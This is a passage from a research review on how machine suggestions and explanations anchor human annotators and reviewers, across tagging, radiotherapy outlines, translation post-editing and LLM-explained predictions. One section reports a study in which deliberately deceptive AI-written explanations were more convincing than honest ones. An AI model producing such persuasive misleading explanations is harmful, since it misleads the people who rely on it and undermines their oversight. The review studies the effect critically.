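The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because the tweets used to score the students came from the same 200 used to develop the model. On those tweets, the suggestions matched the expert label 97 per cent of the time in the second group and 94 per cent in the third. A student in the second group who accepted every suggestion without reading the tweets would have scored 97 per cent, compared with the group's actual 91. Only about two of the suggestions for the 60 scored tweets were wrong, too few to show how students handle errors. A steady acceptance rate shows that the suggestions' influence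 did not grow, but it does not rule out a constant influence.

Beck, Lee and colleagues also removed one student from the third group, who had spent less than a second per tweet on average and accepted almost every suggestion. Removing this student was sensible for the dataset, but it excluded the study's clearest case of automation bias from the results. With groups this small, individual students can greatly affect a group's score. In the first half, the second and third groups received suggestions from the same model, yet they scored 90 and 84 per cent.

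### Scattered errors and systematic ones

Concern about machine suggestions is older than language models. In the early 1990s, the makers of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with a grammatical tag on every word, found that tagging by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's tags and produced about 50 per cent more errors. By 2010, most researchers accepted that suggestions saved time, and Fort and Sagot wanted to know what kinds of error remained.

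Two annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand and later corrected machine-tagged versions of the same sentences. Half of the machine-tagged versions came from a tagger with 96.4 per cent accuracy, and half came from one with 81.6 per cent accuracy that was trained on only 50 sentences.

| Share of tags correct | By hand | After correcting the better tagger | By hand | After correcting the weaker tagger |
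|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Second annotator | 94.1% | 97.1% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The second annotator, who was less accurate by hand, did better with either tagger. The first did markedly worse with the weaker one, getting about 12 more of the 523 words wrong despite having tagged the same sentences before. Fort and Sagot thought the extra errors were so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them, and both annotators said they had concentrated harder without suggestions. This looks more like automation bias than like anchoring in a person who was checking every word.

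The better tagger hardly changed the first annotator's accuracy, but it changed the kind of errors the annotator made. The errors were scattered when the annotator worked by hand, but with suggestions they included the tagger's habitual mistake of marking past participles as adjectives. Combining several people's tags would not remove a mistake they had all copied from the same tagger. Two annotators and 50 sentences are too few to establish how common this is, but the results show that an annotator can adopt a tagger's errors without any noticeable change in accuracy.

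Correcting the better tagger's output took about 2.5 minutes for ten sentences, compared with 7.5 and 11.5 minutes for tagging by hand. Surprisingly, the weaker tagger's output took about as long to correct as the better one's. Fort and Sagot suggest that annotators spend most of their time reading, which takes equally long however good the tags are, and that corrections add noticeably to the time only when there are very many of them. Overlooked errors may also be part of the explanation, because annotators spend no time correcting errors they miss.

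### Outlines that stop short of the right place

People who move a suggested outline or box can stop partway, as insufficient adjustment predicts. The best measurement of this comes from radiotherapy for bladder cancer. The bladder changes shape from day to day, so software redraws the target outline on each new scan and a physician corrects it before treatment.

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, had 13 physicians correct suggested outlines on stored scans. Over three sessions, each physician saw the same cases with starting outlines from three methods, without knowing which method had produced which outline. The researchers focused on 13 short stretches of outline where two of the methods differed by more than 5 millimetres. They determined the correct position of each stretch from nearby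 landmarks, such as bone, rather than from anyone's drawing.

The physicians' corrections left 70 per cent of the starting error on average. The most thorough physician left 43 per cent, and another left essentially all of it. When the same physician corrected the same stretch from two different starting outlines, the worse start led to the worse result in 151 of 169 pairs. In 119 of those pairs, the physician made the larger edit to the worse outline, so the problem had not simply been overlooked, but the edit was still too small.

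This is stronger evidence than most studies of suggestions provide, because a blurred scan could explain why a physician draws a line in the wrong place, but not why the same physician draws it in different places depending on where the software first put it. If a physician's own judgement is right on average, leaving 70 per cent of the error in the software's outline is equivalent to giving that outline a weight of 0.70 in the final answer. The corresponding weight for the pathology experts' cell counts was 0.44.

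Experience helped a little, as physicians with more than two years of practice in drawing outlines left about 12 to 13 percentage points less of the starting error in place than the least experienced group. A consensus outline combining all the physicians' corrections still retained about 62 per cent of the starting error.

The physicians' caution may have been reasonable in general, even though it left the outlines wrong in the selected places. Guberina and colleagues had chosen places where at least one method was badly wrong, and over the rest of the outline the two methods typically differed by less than 2 millimetres. Someone who has learned that outlines are usually close to right will hesitate to move one by 7 millimetres.

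The insufficient adjustment here looks more like a blend of the physician's judgement and the software's than like a search that stops at the first acceptable position. If physicians had stopped there, two starting outlines that were both too far out would have ended up in about the same place. Instead, the worse outline stayed worse about as often when the starting outlines were far apart (91 per cent of pairs) as when they were closer together (88 per cent).

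### When editing matches drawing from scratch

Editing an AI's outline is at least as good as drawing by hand for some organs, but it was worse for the prostate in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025). Two oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand and, two months later, edited outlines drawn by an AI. Each outline's score was its overlap with one agreed by a panel of experts, where 1 is a perfect match. For the prostate, the AI scored 0.74. The two oncologists scored 0.81 and 0.80 by editing, but 0.85 and 0.83 by hand. Editing therefore improved on the AI's score by about two thirds as much as drawing by hand did. The oncologists always edited second, so practice should have favoured editing.

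For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges, the edited outlines overlapped with the panel's about as well as the hand-drawn ones, and sometimes better. The AI was already good at outlining these, so less error carried over. Arjmandi and colleagues add that the oncologists may have decided deliberately that the prostate outlines were good enough. When the researchers made new treatment plans from each set of outlines, all the plans met the hospital's standards. Stopping early may therefore have made little difference to treatment, but a model trained on the edited outlines would still learn the remaining error.

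An earlier study, *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT*, found no bias. Radiation oncologists judged whether outlines needed correction, and they accepted 89 of 96 edited outlines and 85 of 96 hand-drawn ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the test measured only whether an outline was acceptable, and an acceptable outline can still lie too close to where the software put it. The verdicts on the two outlines differed in only 12 of the 96 comparisons, so the test could also have missed a moderate bias in either direction.

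The amount of editing is a poor substitute for such comparisons. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* reports that staff at one clinic edited less after the first two months and eventually left about 40 per cent of the software's outlines unchanged. Growing trust could explain this, but the software had also improved, the clinic had changed some of its drawing conventions, and staff said they had stopped making edits that didn't matter for treatment.

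### Boxes around cars

People also seem to correct suggested boxes too little in images for self-driving cars, though the evidence is less conclusive. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to tighten boxes that a detector had drawn around cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They scored each box by the area it shared with the correct box, divided by the total area the two covered. The detector averaged 86.9 per cent, and people who saw only its boxes raised this to 88.3 per cent. All of them had reached at least 90 per cent on a practice image, which suggests that they could have improved the boxes further, although the practice image may have been easier.

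These reviewers also adjusted many boxes that were already well placed and mostly left alone those for which the detector's position estimates were least certain, which needed the most work. Visibility may explain this, since uncertain boxes tend to surround objects that are distant or half hidden. If a reviewer can't see where a car ends, many positions look acceptable, including the one already on the screen, while even a small gap around a clearly visible car looks wrong. The pattern could therefore still fit insufficient adjustment, even though that account implies that people correct large errors and leave small ones. The study had no group that drew boxes from scratch, so it can't separate the influence of the detector's box from the difficulty of seeing the object.

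Very poor suggestions may lose their influence because people discard them. *FocalClick-XL* (2025), a paper on software for tracing objects in images, describes a user study in which people preferred to discard a suggested outline that overlapped the correct one by less than 75 per cent. Slightly or moderately wrong suggestions would then do more lasting damage than very poor ones, because people keep them as a starting point.

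### Edited translations

In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) compared edited machine translations with translations written from scratch across five translation directions. He described the edited texts as showing the usual traits of translated text, such as simpler wording and influence from the source language, in exaggerated form. In his account, the machine draft primes the translator and leaves traces in the finished text.

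*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edited translations stay close to the draft the editors were given. Human editors had corrected Hindi translations of 24,220 English passages produced by an older system, Amazon's translation service. The researchers counted the word changes needed to turn that system's output, and a newer model's, into the edited text, relative to the text's length. The edited text was closer to the older system's output in 55.3 per cent of passages and to the newer model's in 23.7 per cent, with the rest tied. The researchers conclude that editors correct a draft instead of translating afresh.

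That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the similarity is due to anchoring. Editors have no reason to change a good translation, and two systems can translate the same sentence well in different words. Even a translator who had seen neither output might have come closer to the older system's style. Better evidence of anchoring is that the edited texts used a formal Hindi word for "enter" where the study's style guide required the English word in Hindi script. The formal word is correct, though too formal, so an editor has little reason to question it.

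The quality of a suggested draft, as well as its wording, can carry over into the final version. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a comparison of three systems on specialised texts, professional translators produced poorer final versions when they started from poorer drafts. A second group of editors, experts in language technology, did not show this pattern with the weakest system, and their edits were better on average. The study doesn't show why, but the difference between the groups suggests that a bad draft need not lead to a bad translation.

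## Explanations shown alongside a prediction

A suggested label gives the reviewer the model's conclusion without its reasons. Many tools add an explanation in the hope that reviewers will correct the model better if they can see why it reached its answer.

What the explanation looks like depends on the model. Logistic regression, a simple method for choosing between two classes, calculates a score:

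score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the item, such as a person's years of education, and each b is the weight the model has learned for that feature. The base value b₀ is the same for every item. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Software can draw the products b₁x₁, b₂x₂ and so on as bars. The bars describe the model's calculation exactly because these are the numbers it adds up. For images and text, the usual explanation highlights the regions or words that most influenced the prediction. Language models produce written explanations, which may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

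Suppose a classifier wrongly labels an email about baseball as "hockey". If the software highlights the word "thanks", the reviewer can see that the model had no good reason for the label and will probably read the email more carefully. If it highlights "Detroit", a city with a professional team in both sports, the label seems to have some support, and the reviewer focuses on a word that doesn't distinguish the two sports. An explanation could therefore make a wrong prediction easier to reject or more persuasive.

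To find out which happens, an experiment needs a group that sees the prediction without the explanation. Otherwise, researchers cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

### Teaching a model to predict incomes

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested explanations with online workers whose labels trained a model as they worked. The workers judged from census records whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. They first practised on 20 records and learned the right answer to each. In the main task, a logistic regression model selected the records for which its predictions were least certain and was refitted after every answer.

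The analysis covered 36 participants, 12 in each of three groups. The first group saw only the record. The second also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw both plus a bar chart of the base value and the five features that contributed most to the prediction. Each participant labelled 20 records for an early model, which started from two labelled examples, and 20 for a late model, which had learned from 200 more.

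| | Record only | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the early model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Agreement with the late model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy of labels, early | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy of labels, late | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Early model's accuracy afterwards | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Late model's accuracy afterwards | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

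People who saw both the prediction and the explanation agreed with the model significantly more often than people who saw neither, but no other difference between the groups was significant. The experiment can't show how much the explanation contributed, as Ghai and colleagues acknowledge. People who saw both agreed with the model only four to five percentage points more often than people who saw the prediction alone, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size in groups this small.

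The shift looks more like anchoring than sensible deference. The queried records were the ones the model was least certain about, so its predictions carried little information. The explanation group also trusted the early model less than the unaided group did (2.4 against 3.1 on a five-point scale), yet agreed with it more often. Automation bias, which involves relying on the system, would not obviously produce that combination.

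Neither label accuracy nor the amount the models learned fell significantly, but this is weak reassurance because each group gave only 240 labels per model. With so few labels, chance alone could move the difference in accuracy between two groups by 8 or 9 points either way. The early drop from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent is therefore compatible with anything from a true loss of about 12 points to a true gain of about 5.

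Anchoring of this size would have been hard to detect through accuracy in any case. If seeing the prediction only pulled people towards it, 8 points of extra agreement could lower their accuracy by at most 8 points, and only if every extra agreement was with a wrong prediction. If the early model was right on half of the records it chose, and people switched to its answer in a random selection of their disagreements with it, the expected loss would be about 3 points. That is close to the observed drop but far too small for 12 people per group to confirm. The late model was an even weaker test of learning, because 20 more labels changed its accuracy by no more than 0.2 points in any group.

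### When the model's reasons shape the feedback

The explanations also changed what people wrote. Ghai and colleagues invited everyone who saw a prediction to explain their answer. Those who saw only the prediction almost always named the features they thought should determine the answer, such as occupation and education. Of the 12 who saw the chart, 9 commented on its features and weights. One accepted all the weights except the one for marital status, which they said should count "somewhat less".

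In this second kind of anchoring, the model's output influences the content of the feedback as well as the label. For example, a person who asks for "somewhat less" weight on marital status starts from the model's weight.

Such comments can be valuable. Participants asked why the model counted being female against someone and divorce in someone's favour. They could hardly have asked this without the chart. They also rated explanations of right predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones, so the charts seemed to reveal some bad reasoning. But people who reject a prediction are likely to dislike its explanation too. Among the predictions that people rejected, there was only weak evidence that they rated explanations differently depending on whether the prediction was right.

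Omissions are harder to find this way. If a model ignores a feature it should use, the chart has no bar for it, and the reviewer has to think of the feature unprompted. One participant wrote that the model should take age into account, but the records had only eight features, five of which could appear in the chart, so there was little to overlook. A reviewer would have more trouble noticing which of several hundred words in a document a model had wrongly ignored.

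The comments don't prove that the charts made people think less about omissions. Ghai and colleagues did not count how often each group mentioned a missing feature. They also asked only the explanation group to rate the explanation and say why, so that group's remarks about it were partly answers to that question.

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *No Explainability without Accountability*. They had 180 people review 20 emails that a classifier had labelled "hockey" or "baseball". Everyone saw the prediction, and half also saw highlighting on the three words that influenced it most. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three words that should have decided it.

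Among the people who named words, those who had seen the highlighting took 28 per cent of their choices from the model's three words, and those who had not took 21 per cent. Both groups answered the same question, so the highlighting is the most likely cause. The effect is small, roughly one extra model word for every five emails. The classifier had learned from only 16 emails and highlighted many unhelpful words, which may be why people mostly chose other words.

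The repeated words did no visible harm. When Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's word feedback to the classifier, its average accuracy rose from 76.5 to 86.2 per cent, by about the same amount with and without highlighting. But hockey emails are easy to tell from baseball emails. Participants knew the right label for 91 per cent of them and could presumably think of good words whatever the screen showed. Feedback would suffer more on tasks where people rely on the explanation to work out what matters.

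Highlighting did help people see that the classifier was weak overall. Those who saw it were more frustrated and trusted the classifier less, and those who could give no feedback had the worst experience. In a second experiment with a 94 per cent accurate classifier, 80 per cent of those who saw highlighting considered the classifier good enough, compared with 65 per cent of those who did not. A fairer opinion of a model is useful, but reviewers can't use it to identify which predictions are wrong, and these emails were too easy to test whether highlighting helps them do so.

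### ChatGPT's reasons for calling a post an advert

In *Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023), 11 volunteers decided whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Some saw only the caption. Others also saw key words and a short reason from ChatGPT, for example that a discount code suggested a brand partnership. The screen did not show ChatGPT's label, though the reason often revealed it. No group saw the label without a reason, so the study cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the reason.

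When people saw the reasons, the share of posts that everyone in a group labelled the same way rose by 8 percentage points. The majority label matched ChatGPT's on 90.5 per cent of posts, compared with 85.5 per cent without the reasons. Differences between the people in the two groups could explain part of this. However, four volunteers labelled the posts both ways, and their majority label matched ChatGPT's on 78.5 per cent of posts without the reasons and 87 per cent with them. They labelled only slightly more posts as sponsored when they saw the reasons (54.5 per cent, up from 53.1), so they must have changed labels in both directions. Bertaglia and colleagues take this as a sign of bias towards the model, though four people are too few to confirm it.

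They also warn that agreement is not the same as accuracy. The only accuracy check used posts with an open disclosure such as "#ad", where the score rose from 90.6 to 93.8 per cent. This check couldn't show whether people got better at finding undisclosed adverts, which was the purpose of the exercise.

The researchers had told ChatGPT to favour "sponsored" when in doubt, so that it would catch more hidden adverts. If its explanations anchor annotators, that preference can carry over into the human labels, and anyone who later uses those labels to test ChatGPT will count some of its biased answers as correct.

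### Written reasons from language models

More recent experiments include the control group that earlier ones lacked. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Each person labelled 20 responses in each of five conditions: without AI, with a suggested label, and with the label plus highlighting, written reasons or both. GPT-4 suggested the labels, which were right 80 per cent of the time.

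When the suggested label was wrong, people chose it 53 per cent of the time without seeing it, 71 per cent when they saw only the label and 77 per cent when they also saw written reasons. Most of the increase therefore came from seeing the label. Written reasons also reduced how often people rejected correct suggestions, from 17 to 14 per cent. These two effects of the reasons largely cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. Highlighting had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions or rejected correct ones. Any explanation raised the typical time per item from about 6 seconds to between 10 and 13.

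Chen and colleagues ensured that the first five suggestions in every condition were correct so that early errors would not damage confidence in the AI. This may have raised acceptance throughout. Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations do not remove such order effects.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people hard yes-or-no questions and showed them a fictional language model's answers, with or without a paragraph of supporting detail. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used science and mathematics problems that most participants could not solve. One group of 25 saw only the model's answer. Other groups also saw an argument that the answer was right, or the model's reasoning trace, which is the long working text it produces before answering.

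The table shows how often people accepted the model's answers with and without a written explanation. The figures for Chen and colleagues combine tutors and other participants.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, written reasons | 83% → 86% | 71% → 77% |
| Kim and colleagues, supporting paragraph | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for the answer | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% |
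| Palod and colleagues, reasoning trace | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% |

Written explanations raised acceptance of right answers in every row and of wrong answers in most. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct. But in their figures, the trace left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47 per cent, in the group with no explanation. Each person saw four wrong answers, so a difference of 14 points between two groups could be chance. Chance could also explain the most encouraging result, that acceptance of wrong answers fell to 47 per cent when people saw arguments on both sides.

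*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from a preregistered experiment with 320 participants, which included the same kind of income task that Ghai and colleagues used. The control group saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while three other groups also saw a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the model significantly more often with the neutral narrative than with the prediction alone. The extreme style had a weaker effect, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing. None of the narratives changed accuracy, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

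The difference between the tasks may partly explain this. Someone who couldn't have solved a physics problem can sometimes still spot a wrong step in its solution. But an explanation of why a married manager probably earns a high salary sounds equally sensible whether or not this particular manager earns one, so it gives the reader little help in telling a good prediction from a bad one.

Explanations can also make people less inclined to check an answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 65 per cent of people said they would probably ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer without an explanation, but only 28 per cent said so when the wrong answer included one. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer further questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.2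 to 4.4 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61 to 63 per cent. People who overestimate how well they understand a model may also be too sure of their corrections to its reasoning.

Those corrections may have nothing to do with the model that made the prediction. Palod and colleagues had a different language model write the arguments for each answer, so the arguments could not describe how the first model had reached it. Participants nevertheless found 83 per cent of them helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer, compared with 57 per cent of the reasoning traces. Editing such an argument improves it but does not identify a fault in the model that made the prediction.

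### Misleading explanations

Explanations can be written to make a wrong answer as convincing as possible. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate how true a series of news headlines or trivia statements were. After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the labels, and another also saw reasons written by GPT-3.

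Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with reasons, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people, but they did find an explanation less credible when its reasons failed to support its verdict. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so the experiment shows how persuasive well-made misleading explanations can be but does not measure how often ordinary ones mislead.

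At least one of the study's printed examples has its labels reversed. It treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If other trivia items had similar mistakes, some of the people counted as deceived had accepted a true explanation.

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) studied the kind of judgements that go into benchmarks for language models. People read GPT-4o's argument for an answer to a common-sense question, against it, or both, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 to 5. The paper compared these ratings with ratings from an earlier study that showed no arguments. Nobody saw a verdict without an argument, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of learning whether the model's output supported the answer.

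Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against right answers lowered their ratings by more than a full point. Arguments for right answers also lowered their ratings, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers become suspicious when someone argues for an obvious answer. An explanation can push a judgement away from the answer it supports, which a simple account of anchoring would not predict.

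Three wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment provide the clearest case of an explanation exposing an error, because their explanations contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Without those figures, the explanation would have been just as wrong, but readers would have had no contradiction to notice. People still accepted 70 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

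## The order of right and wrong outputs in a debugging session

A reviewer in a debugging session judges dozens of outputs in a row and soon forms an opinion of the model. Researchers disagree about whether the order of a model's successes and failures makes people's corrections worse, partly because they measured different things. Some scored the corrections themselves, while others asked about trust or counted mistakes on a related task.

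### How an early impression could affect later corrections

Suppose a reviewer expects the next output to be wrong with probability p. Checking it costs effort c, and catching an error is worth b to the reviewer. Checking is then worthwhile if

p · b > c

Suppose c is 0.3 times b, so a reviewer checks an output only if they think the chance of an error is above 30 per cent. A reviewer who has seen the model get 8 of its first 20 outputs right expects an error 60 per cent of the time, and so checks the next one. Another who has seen it get 16 of 20 right expects an error only 20 per cent of the time, and accepts the next output unchecked. If the model then gets worse, the second reviewer won't notice without checking, and may keep trusting it because of its early results. The first reviewer keeps checking and finds out if the model improves.

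Both reviewers are being reasonable, since the first 20 outputs are evidence about the next 20. The harm arises when the early outputs are unrepresentative. The inequality also implies that order should matter little when checking takes little effort. If reviewers can tell at a glance whether an output is right, c is close to zero and both check everything.

People's impression of a system could also strengthen anchoring when they do check its outputs. Someone who trusts a face detector may see a face in a blur because the detector put a box there.

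### When the model chooses the items

In active learning and explanatory interactive learning, an algorithm chooses the items, so the reviewer's impression rests on a sample that depends on the model itself. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, point out that such a sample can flatter the model. A model may have "unknown unknowns", regions in which it is confidently wrong. An algorithm that asks about the items on which the model is uncertain will tend to skip those regions, so the reviewer doesn't see some of the worst mistakes. Popordanoska and colleagues call the result narrative bias. In their experiments they measured it as

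narrative bias = model's score on the items chosen − model's score on a test set

The score is F1, which combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A positive value means the session makes the model look better than it is.

An artificial dataset illustrates the problem. It has 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points grouped in 25 small clusters. After 140 queries, the algorithm was still selecting points near the red clusters it had already found and had not queried the others. The classifier's average score was 0.52 on the test set and about 0.34 higher on the items chosen for review.

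On ordinary data, the same selection rule usually made the model look worse than it was, with a negative bias in 12 of 15 real datasets. This fits Teso and Kersting's point that informative selection favours items the model is likely to get wrong. The bias became positive in all 15 only after the researchers planted clusters of serious hidden errors in the data. Whether a session makes a model look better than it is therefore depends on whether the model makes confident mistakes, which the reviewer can't know in advance.

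Popordanoska and colleagues were concerned with which items reviewers see, and Pesenti and colleagues reasonably extended the argument to the order in which they see them. If an algorithm presents a batch from the most to the least uncertain item, errors will tend to come first and the model will seem to improve during the session. If the feedback works, the model also improves with each update, so early sessions contain more errors than later ones. A team can shuffle the items within a batch, but this doesn't remove the difference between sessions. Pesenti and colleagues note that avoiding order effects between sessions would require different reviewers for each session.

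As a remedy, Popordanoska and colleagues propose letting the person choose the examples. Software summarises the whole model as a set of if-then rules, usually between 5 and 30, and the person looks for a wrong rule and supplies a counterexample. One rule, from data on hepatitis patients, predicts death for patients aged 39 to 48 with a blood enzyme above a certain level. A doctor could quickly say whether that makes sense. On the artificial dataset, the approach raised the average test score from 0.52 to 0.70, but on most of the unaltered real datasets it did about as well as the alternatives.

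All of these results come from simulated supervisors. A real person who looks for mistakes will mostly see mistakes, and may come to underestimate the model. The rules are also model output, so they could anchor the person's idea of which features matter.

### Kitchen rules and cooking videos

The main evidence that order matters comes from *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), in which students reviewed 30 cooking videos with a search tool built on a real neural network. They had to decide whether kitchen staff had followed a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. A student could search for a combination such as "wash, carrot, sink", and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches.

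Four of the rules involved things the tool detected reliably, such as carrots, and four involved things it detected badly, such as pineapples. A ninth rule, always in the middle of the list, checked whether participants were paying attention. About half of the 110 participants in the analysis had the rules the tool handled well at the top of the list and those it handled badly at the bottom. The rest had the reverse order. Roughly half of each group also saw explanations of the tool's results.

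Students who saw the tool's strengths first gave more wrong answers about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first. Partial eta squared, the share of the remaining variation that a factor explains after other factors are accounted for, was 0.058. With two groups of about equal size, that corresponds to a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. Students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated the tool's accuracy on the things it detected well (partial eta squared 0.056) and were less confident in those estimates. Explanations did not change either result.

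Nourani and colleagues conclude that early successes caused automation bias, but the behavioural evidence for this is weak. Too much trust in the tool might have led students who saw its strengths first to run fewer searches or finish sooner, yet the groups did not differ significantly in searches per rule or in time. The strengths-first students did report using the explanations more. However, the test of that difference treated the three ratings from each of 54 students as if they came from 162 different people, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

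Fatigue is another possible cause. The rules about weaknesses were presumably harder to judge, because the tool gave misleading results for them. Students who started with the strengths reached these rules at the end of a task that took about 20 minutes, while the others judged them at the start. Separate error counts for the two kinds of rule might have helped to distinguish fatigue from misplaced trust, but the paper does not report them.

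Nourani and colleagues also cite an experiment by Antino Kim, Mochen Yang and Jingjing Zhang, in which early errors reduced people's reliance on an algorithm while later errors reduced it only temporarily. This result fits a lasting first impression better than fatigue, but it too concerns reliance on advice rather than the quality of corrections.

### A larger repeat, and the effect of people's backgrounds

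*User Profiling in Human-AI Design* (Nourani, Hashky and Ragan, 2024) repeated the task with the same software and found a smaller effect on errors. All 376 participants in the analysis saw explanations. Those who saw the system's strengths first again made more errors, and this time they were also faster. The reported test statistic implies a partial eta squared of about 0.015, or a gap of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

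The greater speed suggests less checking, which supports the idea that early successes make people rely on a tool. The researchers also approximated agreement with the AI by counting right answers on its strong topics and wrong answers on its weak ones, but they report no effect of order on this measure. Order also had no overall effect on how accurately people judged the tool's strengths, so the repeat did not reproduce the other main finding of 2021. The same research group ran the repeat, so an independent study would be more convincing.

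Participants completed questionnaires about their personality and attitudes to AI before the task, and an algorithm sorted them into two clusters, which the researchers labelled sceptics and optimists. Order and cluster together affected how people judged the tool's strengths. Among people who saw the strengths first, sceptics tended to underestimate the tool more than optimists did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The clusters did not differ in errors on the task, whereas sceptics and supporters of AI did in Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions tables.

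*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) fits such differences into a general account of how impressions form. It is a longer report on the same 110 students, so it adds no new evidence about order. In this account, a person's long-term past, recent experience with a system and present use all influence one another. What happens in one session becomes part of the experience a reviewer brings to the next. If this is right, an experiment with new users captures only the beginning of the process, because a reviewer who has worked with a model for months has seen far more than 20 outputs.

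Expertise may also matter. Nourani and colleagues refer to an earlier experiment of theirs in which first impressions affected the trust of people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust to what they observed. A plausible reason is that early errors give a bad impression only to people who recognise them. Clinics and translation agencies employ experts to correct models, so results from laypeople could understate the effect of first impressions there. But experts can also catch later errors more easily, and trust ratings don't show which of these tendencies would affect corrections more.

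### Correcting boxes around clear faces

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied people who could correct the system, unlike those in the kitchen task. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs with boxes drawn around faces, supposedly by an AI. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with errors in 18 of the 90 photographs. The system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds, stayed at 80 per cent, or fell from 90 to 70.

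About half of the participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and learned that the system would use this feedback to update itself between rounds. The others only marked each result as correct or incorrect. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Trust did not differ significantly by whether accuracy rose, stayed constant or fell, although participants' answers showed that they had clearly noticed the changes.

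The result for order is weaker than it looks. Only about 51 people saw each pattern of accuracy, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of order. The researchers measured trust only once, at the end. If some people gave more weight to the first round and others to the last, the two tendencies could have cancelled out.

More importantly, Honeycutt and colleagues did not analyse how good the corrections were, and their design left little room for them to vary. They avoided boxes that only partly covered a face, so nobody could make the partial corrections found in the radiotherapy study. They also excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of either the right or the wrong results. The remaining participants could evidently see the errors well, which is when order should matter least.

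Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable, because the person has to stop and act. If so, corrections might counteract a good first impression, since a reviewer who has just fixed several boxes would remember those errors and have reason to distrust the next box.

Later evidence for this is mixed. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, combined part of the original data with data from new participants, for a total of 107 people, and kept the system's accuracy at 80 per cent throughout. They separately varied whether participants corrected boxes and whether participants believed the system was learning. Believing that it was learning had no significant effect on any measure. Participants who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the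 worse, but the difference in perceived accuracy just missed significance, and trust did not differ significantly. The abstract states that perceived accuracy and trust both fell, which the 2020 experiment supports better than this one.

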